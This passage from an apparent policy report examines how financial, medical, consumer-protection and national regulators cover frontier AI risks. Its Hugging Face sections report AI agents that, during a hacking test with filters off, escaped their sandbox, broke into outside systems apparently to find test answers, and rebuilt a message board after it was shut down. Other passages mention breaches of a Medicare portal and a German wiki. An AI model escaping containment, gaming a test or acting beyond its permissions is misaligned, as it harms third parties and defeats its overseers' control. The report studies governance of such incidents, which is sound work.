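- track outside software, including open-source code, and fix flaws in it;
- limit access to their systems and consider AI-enabled defences;
- prepare to recover quickly from an attack, and consider whether their insurance is adequate.

A footnote adds that the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank would be unwise to ignore the statement. If attackers later exploited a flaw that the bank had left open for months, its supervisor could cite both the public warning about this threat and the rules on operational resilience, which require firms to keep important services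 running through disruption.

The twenty-jurisdiction study found the same pattern elsewhere. It counts a recommendation as "enforceable soft law" if it isn't legally binding but comes from a body with enforcement powers. Of the 55 such provisions it found, 15 came from the British joint statement and three other financial documents, from South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. A fifth financial document, from India, contributed none because an advisory committee had written it. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a financial regulator already knows the firms it is writing to and can raise the matter at their next meeting.

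The study did not check whether any regulator had used its enforcement powers or whether firms had changed their behavior. Readers can also easily mistake guidance about AI for control over it. The measures in the British statement, for example, all make banks harder to attack without reducing the models' ability to attack them.

### Medical devices and approval before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop some products before anyone uses them. Manufacturers must show evidence that a high-risk medical device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, they must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most low-risk devices need no advance review.

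A company that wants to sell software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans states this intended use to the FDA and shows how often the software misses a stroke or raises a false alarm. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. Because software changes more often than physical devices do, Congress let the FDA in 2022 approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A manufacturer that stays within the plan can update its software without applying again each time.

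The FDA's authority over medical devices is stronger than any power a bank supervisor has over a developer, but it depends on the product's intended use. A general-purpose assistant does not normally become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms. If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic product on the same model, the FDA can examine that product. FDA approval would provide little information about the model's other uses, and the supplier would have to control which version of the model it used.

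### Consumer protection and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices across most of the American economy, so it doesn't need to wait for a model to enter a particular industry. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

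A developer's promises can become a legal risk. If a company advertises that its agents stay within their permissions and knows that they often do not, the FTC may have a deception case. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to make promises too vague to prove false.

The FTC's authority over unfair practices could cover more of frontier AI, but the case is harder to make. Hugging Face was not a consumer of OpenAI's product when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The FTC would probably have to show that the attack injured consumers, for example by exposing the data of people who used Hugging Face, and that those people could not have protected themselves. The FTC has brought many data-security cases on similar reasoning, though usually against the company that held the data.

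The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation covers METR as well as the developers. The FTC has limited power to bring cases against nonprofits such as METR, so it may be investigating METR mainly to find out what the group learned from analysing the companies' incidents. Even so, evaluators might be less willing to examine an accident if doing so leads to a federal investigation of them.

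On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Axios reporter Maria Curi says in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials would make sense if the FTC were considering whether the companies had misled their customers. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes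 to the design of its models.

By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation is not an accusation that anyone broke the law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies should answer for harm done by their chatbots, and that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, developers will find it harder to blame their agents for such harm.

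Even a successful case might not cost a developer much at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers through the courts. However, the FTC can obtain a 20-year order and fine the company for violating it. Such an order could require a security programme with outside assessments, which is close to what a specialised regulator might demand. The FTC has also made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data.

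How the agency uses these powers depends heavily on who runs it. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that supplying the tool was itself unlawful. A year later, under new leadership, it set the order aside. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025. The five-seat commission had only two members, both Republicans, when a third Republican nominee appeared before the Senate, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published in translation as *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. A developer planning years of safety work can't easily predict what a future commission will consider unfair.

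State officials can act even if the FTC does not. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

### How much of AI do these regulators cover?

The twenty-jurisdiction study, which excludes the United States and China, gives the best count of what sector rules do elsewhere. Of its 101 documents, 25 deal with a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Finance has the most, with 21. Only 25 of the 97 provisions apply to the companies that provide AI, and only four, none of them enforceable, treat the general-purpose model itself as the thing to evaluate. The enforceable sector provisions all concern systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

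The researchers also identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, of which 113 existed before they took on that role. About half of the 144 have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI do. Governments have mostly left enforcement powers with older regulators and given new bodies the job of understanding the technology.

For the United States, Hung and colleagues measured how much detail federal AI documents give to each sector, as well as how often they mention it. A document scored well on a sector only if it described specific controls or obligations, typically in several sentences. Most documents that mentioned a sector did not get that far. Their fuller score subtracts both frequency and detail from the experts' rating of vulnerability:

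rescaled vulnerability − √(share of documents × adjusted detail).

"Adjusted detail" is the proportion of the relevant documents that go into detail, raised slightly so that brief mentions still count. Suppose a sector has a vulnerability of 0.75 and appears in 30% of the documents on some risk. If none of them goes into detail, adjusted detail is 0.1 and the score is about 0.58. If all of them do, adjusted detail is 1 and the score falls to about 0.20.

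The researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents. They chose it after comparing several models with human experts on six documents, a small test for a collection of this size. The collection omits general rules, which matters particularly in finance because it excludes the 2011 guidance on bank models.

### The British choice

The United Kingdom has chosen to rely on its sector regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply these principles but did not put them in law. The government reasoned that the same technology poses different risks in a hospital and a shop, that each regulator understands its own field, and that a statute could burden small companies and soon go out of date.

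Parts of this have worked as intended. The joint statement on frontier AI came out within weeks of Mythos, while a bill would have taken many months. The day before the statement, the FCA reopened a channel for collecting examples of good and poor uses of AI in finance, according to *Busy Week for AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. A regulator can use such examples to explain its rules without rewriting them.

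The results are uneven outside finance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 16 relevant British documents, but only two were binding law, and each covered a single sector. Of the 44 British provisions it found, only two concerned reporting serious incidents. Existing laws can also leave gaps. In early 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated the social network X over sexualised images of real people made with the Grok chatbot. But it said it could not investigate the creation of such images on Grok's standalone service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

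Funding has been another weakness. In 2024 the government set aside £10 million to help all its regulators prepare for AI, which the House of Commons science committee called clearly insufficient. The government had given ten times as much to launch the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute has expertise that many regulators lack. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But it has no power to make a developer fix the problems it finds.

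Ministers had already accepted that their approach did not fit frontier models well. In 2024 the Conservative government acknowledged that it might eventually need binding rules for developers of the most capable systems, and the Labour government that replaced it promised to seek legislation. A government update in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single AI regulator.

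A single regulator could cover areas such as recruitment, which no regulator is responsible for now, and could have authority over developers. But it would start without the FCA's knowledge of financial firms or its regular contact with them, and the joint statement depended on both. Britain could avoid this by leaving banks and hospitals with their present supervisors and giving one body, perhaps the AI Security Institute, legal power over the companies that train the models.

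## Which frontier risks fall outside every sector regulator's remit?

Sector regulators mostly reach AI models through the companies that use them, which works if a regulator can tell in advance who will use a model and what could go wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulators often can't do this for frontier models. It predicts that sector rules, though valuable, will miss some of the most severe risks, because frontier models can develop unexpected abilities, are hard to protect against misuse, and spread quickly. The white paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

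### Surprise, misuse and copying

A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers train it with more data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Either way, nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding new abilities after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3. Researchers had wide access to it for nine months before they discovered how much better it did when they asked it to reason step by step.

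Suppose a developer sells a model for office work, and users later discover that it is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. The hospitals' regulator can tell hospitals to fix the flaws, but it had no say in the model's release. Anthropic discovered the danger of Claude Mythos Preview in its own tests before release, but the officials who warned the banks had to rely on the company having looked for it.

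Misuse is hard to prevent because developers can't fully specify what a model should and shouldn't do. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have got round this, for example by disguising a request as role-play. The same help can also be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's software, and the developer may not be able to tell them apart.

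Stricter refusals can therefore also hinder defenders. Hugging Face reported that safeguards on leading commercial models hampered its defence when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. The company used open-source models instead. OpenAI had switched off some of its own models' safeguards for a test, so in this case safeguards hindered the defender more than the attacker.

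Frontier models spread quickly because using or copying one costs far less than creating it. In 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its announcement, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues warn that such examples may not be typical. Some copying is also useful, as Hugging Face's defence showed. But supervising a developer does not give a regulator control over everyone who copies its model. OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model involved in the attack, but a developer cannot deactivate every copy of a model whose weights are public.

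These arguments show that rules for a few identifiable industries can miss serious risks, but rules for developers might also fail, especially against a model that someone has already copied abroad.

### Harm before there is a product

Some risks arise before anyone buys a model, when the FDA may have no intended use to examine and a bank supervisor may have no contract to rely on.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will usually be more capable than those on sale, and may run with fewer safeguards. Developers can have good reason to remove safeguards, since a test of a model's hacking ability would underestimate it if the usual filters were on. The gap between internal and public models could widen as developers use AI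 to speed up their research.

An internal model can harm outsiders if it escapes or is stolen. It could also interfere with the training or testing of the next model. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask developers which of their internal systems would make such interference possible. A fault introduced that way could reach every bank and hospital that later bought the new model, and their regulators would have had no chance to inspect the training or testing where it began.

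The United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, according to Covino and colleagues. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap by providing a channel for large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (text on Counsel Stack).

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen during this period. Aviation handles this better, since independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as flights by certified aircraft.

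### How a rule for deployers can lower safety

Rules for deployers can miss some risks, and they can also make the products they do cover worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a game between a regulator, a developer and a deployer that adapts the developer's model for one industry.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
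2. The developer and the deployer agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and decides how safe to make it.
4. The deployer adapts the model and decides how much safety to add.
5. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay for it, so revenue equals the product's final level of safety. The developer and the deployer each add some safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount they add, so each further improvement is more expensive. Suppose they split the revenue equally. A company that adds x gains 0.5x in revenue and pays x², so it does best by adding 0.25. With no rule, both companies do this, and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

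If the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the developer adds no safety, because it knows the deployer will have to make up any shortfall. The deployer does all the work and stops at 0.49, so the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The following results come from applying Laufer and colleagues' formulas to an equal split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
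|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The damage is greatest when the minimum is just high enough for the developer to rely on it. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and the rule has no effect. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't make the product less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak minimum will make the product less safe however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share.

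A regulator that applies one minimum safety level to several industries could easily, by accident, set it below the level companies in some of them already reach. In an example with three deployers in different industries, the same minimum lowers safety in two of them.

Setting minimums for both companies can avoid the problem. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without rules. Each would benefit if both spent more on safety, but without a rule the deployer would be tempted to cut its own spending after the developer had invested.

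In the example, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero, and the deployer's extra work would not protect anyone who used the developer's model directly. The game has no direct users, but real developers sell access to the public, including criminals. A rule that makes banks' assistants safer could therefore do nothing about hacking, or even make it easier.

This is only a theoretical possibility. The game uses no data from real companies. It includes no harm to outsiders, assumes companies always face strict penalties for breaking the rules, and treats the developer's and deployer's safety work as interchangeable. The effect does not appear in Tsoy's model of competing deployers. The result is a good reason to check what developers do when their customers come under new rules, but it doesn't show that bank supervision has made AI less safe.

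### Rules written for one task

Many existing rules assume that an AI system does one job. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why having a single job made earlier systems easier to regulate. A lender can train a credit-scoring model on past loans and test it on other loans whose outcomes are known. An examiner can count the errors, check whether the model treats groups of applicants differently, and have someone else repeat the test.

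A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Evaluators often give it something like an exam, but a good score may be a poor guide to how it will perform in an actual job. Some disclosure rules don't suit general-purpose models either. New Mexico's HB 60 calls for information about the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A lender could list income and past defaults, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list to provide.

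Wang and colleagues recommend that governments regulate the uses and impacts of models, along with the whole chain of events that leads to harm, rather than the models themselves. They think a rule covering every use of a model would have to ignore most of what makes particular uses dangerous, leaving regulators to rely on technical measures such as computing power, which are poor guides to harm.

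This argument is persuasive for problems that depend on context. A false legal citation matters in a court filing but hardly at all in a children's story, so a court or professional body is well placed to deal with it. The argument is less persuasive for harm that occurs before a model is used outside the company.

Looking at the whole chain helps with some frontier risks. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, a safeguard that President Biden's executive order promoted. These checks work whichever model the customer consulted, including a foreign one with published weights. But they don't protect against a model that breaks into computers without any user asking it to.

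### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. Agents running on these models escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test.

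OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, but it did not expect them to use that ability on a real business. The attack is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to control a capable model than of abilities appearing without warning.

The agents began trying to escape around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to Covino and colleagues. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability.

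OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Küsters describes how agents that were supposed to work separately had been sharing their discoveries on an improvised message board. OpenAI shut the board down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

### Who could have acted?

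**Requiring precautions.** No American regulator was responsible for checking OpenAI's test environment beforehand. Bank supervisors can influence suppliers through banks' contracts, but that influence did not cover the test because it was not part of any service that banks bought.

It is less clear whether European rules covered the attack. It involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype, though OpenAI later said the prototype was the main model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had security and reporting duties because Sol was available in Europe. Küsters thinks the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the prototype was unreleased.

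Even if European law applied, the EU's AI Office could not enforce the relevant duties until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 of the office's staff work in its safety unit, which may be enough to question a developer about an accident but is probably too few to monitor every dangerous test at every company.

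SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to Mission Local, an official from that office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is doubtful that the attack met every part of that definition.

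KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The reviewers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well it had investigated the problem.

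State investigators, who can compel answers, seem to have learned more than OpenAI had reported publicly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, although it had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested Bonta's claim.

Victims may also learn of a breach late. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected, which it can't do until it discovers the breach. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but a smaller organisation might not have. California's complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites. Australia's privacy law follows the same rule, so a government agency could remain unaware of a breach, and unable to warn citizens, until the developer chose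 to disclose it.

The EU's rules do require developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported in time.

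In 2024, Anderljung and Korinek found that the US government had no power designed to stop the release of a dangerous model. It might have been able to use presidential emergency powers, the FTC's authority over unfair practices, or controls on information about weapons of mass destruction, but officials would have had to adapt laws written for other purposes. A judge could order a company to stop only after someone learned of the danger and brought a case.

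No outside body could have acted quickly enough during the attack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours until staff intervened. A regulator could hardly assemble the facts and issue an order in two hours, so it would need to require automatic shutdowns in advance. OpenAI later paused some of its work voluntarily.

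OpenAI apparently didn't intend the attack on Hugging Face, which makes a criminal case under hacking law difficult. If a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same attack, the United States would probably have treated it as criminal espionage and responded with an indictment or sanctions, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED.

State officials turned to more general laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law in July (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By early August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware later issued its own subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following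 Hugging Face hack*).

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. Attorney General Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could matter more than the money if it forces OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

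### The gaps, risk by risk

The attack exposed weaknesses in every part of the existing system, but that system covers some other frontier risks better, including biological misuse. American law makes it a crime to develop biological weapons, and federal agencies control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. These restrictions apply whether a would-be attacker got advice from a textbook or an AI model.

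Anderljung and colleagues think existing laws should also cover someone who deliberately builds a specialised AI tool for designing toxins. A general-purpose model is harder to deal with because its developer has a lawful purpose and may not know that the model can help with a weapon. No sector regulator can routinely require the developer to check before release. Criminal law also does little to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to survive or be caught.

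The table below assesses the United States against the five things a regulator needs, leaving aside emergency powers. The ratings are judgments about existing regulators and general law. A "partial gap" means some public body can deal with part of the risk.

| Risk | Mandate | Authority over developer | Suitable power | Expertise and information | Time to act | Law that already applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
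| Cyber misuse | Partial gap: regulators protect some likely targets | Gap | Gap before release | Partial gap | Gap: attacks can outpace repairs | Criminal law on hacking; cybersecurity rules for banks and some other organisations |
| Biological misuse | Partial gap: agencies control pathogens | Gap | Partial gap: controls cover materials | Partial gap: agencies know more about biology than models | Gap once weights are public | Criminal law on biological weapons; biosecurity rules on dangerous pathogens |
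| Loss of control | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap: the harm may be irreversible | Criminal law on hacking, if prosecutors can prove intent; negligence law |
| Internal deployment | Partial gap: states can use general law | Partial gap: mostly after harm | Gap before harm | Gap: outsiders depend on disclosure | Gap | Consumer protection, nuisance and negligence law |
| Failures shared across sectors | Partial gap: each regulator covers its own sector | Partial gap: some influence through contracts | Partial gap | Partial gap: nobody sees every dependency | Partial gap: organisations can prepare backups | Cybersecurity and supplier rules, especially in banking |

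## Are the gaps overstated?

A sceptic can accept most of the table above and still oppose new rules. Some sceptics think existing law covers most of the harm, because the harm happens when someone uses a model. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, think governments writing rules now would target the wrong problems, or distrust the governments that would enforce them. These arguments don't depend on one another, so a good reply to one doesn't answer the others.

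### Harm at the point of use

In *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, makes one of the most careful cases for relying on existing law. It describes many AI harms as "old wine in new bottles". One example, from the European debate, is AI that produces inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits truck drivers' hours, so this would be illegal whatever technology a company used. A special rule about AI and sound would add nothing, and it would miss a company that used bonuses to keep drivers on the road too long.

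The commission also wants governments to compare AI with what would happen without it. The benchmark for a self-driving car should be a licensed human driver, who sometimes crashes. In a remote town, the alternative to a diagnostic tool may be no specialist at all. The same test applies to frontier models. Even a model that gives alarming answers adds little risk if a criminal could get equally good help from a search engine or an accomplice.

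*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion about American federal agencies. It recommends relying on existing powers, at least in the near term, and gives agencies a process for finding out which of their powers apply to AI. Its case study is commercial aviation, which suits the argument well because the regulator must approve an aircraft's design before anyone flies in it. The report also identifies areas where agencies may need more powers.

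The strongest objection to this reasoning is that it assumes someone is using the model for a particular purpose. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no airline, bank or hospital had put the model to work, so sector regulators had no use of it to supervise. The commission's own principles suggest holding the developer accountable in such a case. It recommends making people accountable for the risks they can control, and observes that governments regulate both car makers and drivers. A bank cannot retrain a model it uses, just as a driver cannot correct a badly designed brake. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) goes further and accepts Australia's design standards for imported vehicles as a case where general law was not enough.

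The 2024 paper also excludes artificial general intelligence, because it deals with the uptake of AI that already exists. It is therefore good evidence about mortgage assistants and truck drivers, but not about whether existing law can handle loss of control.

### Existing law first, new law last

Once a government has identified a risk worth regulating, the Productivity Commission would have it take three steps in order.

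1. Check whether existing rules and regulators deal adequately with the risk. If they do, stop there.
2. If they don't, clarify or amend the existing rules, and give regulators the money and training to enforce them.
3. If that still leaves a gap, consider a new law, and pass it only if its benefits exceed its costs.

A new law should be technology-neutral where possible, forbidding a harmful result whatever tool produced it. The commission treats AI-specific laws as a last resort because they will soon go out of date, and it suggests reviewing them about every five years.

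Sexual deepfakes are an example of the second step. People could fake such images before AI, but AI made it easier, and the images spread. In 2024 Australia amended its criminal code to ban sharing sexual images of someone without consent, whether real or fake. Medical products that use AI were a less urgent problem. Australia's medicines regulator reviewed its legislation and found it largely suitable for these products, though it wanted to look further at some definitions and at who is responsible for what.

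In 2025 the Productivity Commission asked every relevant agency to complete a gap analysis of this kind before the government considered any economy-wide AI law. It opposed a 2024 proposal for mandatory "guardrails", which would have turned ten voluntary practices, such as testing and risk planning, into legal duties for high-risk AI. The commission objected that the proposal ignored what existing law already did and could have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk. It estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and it did not want to lose that gain to badly designed rules.

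Business groups mostly agreed. Unions, child-safety organisations and several research groups wanted dedicated legislation sooner. The Human Technology Institute proposed, as a compromise, running a quick gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The commission answered that a law designed without the analyses could not make clear how it fitted with other rules.

The order works well for a product that already has a regulator but less well for a risk that has none, because the commission would assign each gap analysis to the agency with expertise in the relevant use. No agency has expertise in the uses of a model that is still in a laboratory, so a government could finish every review on its list without examining the risks from such a model.

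### Australia changes course

At first the Australian government did much as the commission advised. In December 2025 it published a National AI Plan and put the guardrails on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The government planned to rely on existing law and amend it where necessary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* lists enforceable codes for online services, possible restrictions on apps that create fake nude images, and reviews of copyright and healthcare law. In July 2026 the government announced further safety priorities, which built on work already under way.

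That same month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of legislated AI standards. His press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, contains little about dangerous models. Its most specific promises are about the power and water that data centres use and about protecting artists whose work might be used to train AI.

The government then learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

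On 10 November he announced that AI companies would face mandatory safeguards, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out what frontier companies operating in Australia would have to do:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment;
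- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
- adapt as the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties through significant penalties, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet defined "frontier company", set the penalties or given a start date, so developers cannot tell how demanding the law will be.

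The decision only partly follows the commission's order of steps. A review by several agencies examined the Medicare breach and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, but it studied one incident and was not the full set of gap analyses. One recommendation, to reform the criminal law, belongs to the second step. Information Age reports that the options include a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. The commission had foreseen this kind of gap, where an act is already illegal but it is hard to hold anyone liable when AI is involved. The new regulator belongs to the third step, and ministers are pursuing it at the same time as the criminal law reform, much as the Human Technology Institute had suggested.

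This use of the last resort looks defensible because Australia's data-breach law did not require the developer to report the break-in. But Parliament could have changed that one rule without creating a regulator, and the government has not yet publicly explained why that would not have been enough.

### Washington's preference for existing agencies

The American administration made a choice similar to Australia's original one. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI, a set of recommendations to Congress. It advised against creating a new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in the fields they know, alongside industry-led standards. The White House also recommended that Congress override state laws that unduly burden AI, and prevent states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

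For most everyday uses this is the commission's first step, and the American bank and medical-device regulators show that it can work. But states have supplied most of the legal response to the 2026 attacks. If Congress removed state powers over developers without giving equivalent powers to a federal agency, some of the gaps in the earlier table would widen. The framework does call for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. The government would then be better informed, but no one would gain the power to make a developer fix what the agencies found.

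### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question how soon the largest risks could arrive. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly without escaping human control. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

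Their argument depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. A few people adopt the products early, and eventually organisations change how they work to take advantage of them. Each stage can be slow even when the one before it is fast. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it, not only replace the steam engine.

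A hospital will not let a model prescribe drugs on the strength of exam scores alone, because the model must also be reliable, fit the hospital's work and satisfy its lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor think such obstacles are greatest where mistakes are most dangerous, which gives institutions time to find and correct problems.

They therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to tight control over who can build or possess powerful models. Their example is phishing. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Email filters and web browsers have more information, and they also stop phishing emails that people wrote themselves. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would also concentrate power and leave many users exposed if one of those models failed.

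This argument has a good deal in its favour. In *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister thinks testing models is not enough and wants countries to build up their defences. No regulator can recall a published model, so defences are the only protection that works against every copy.

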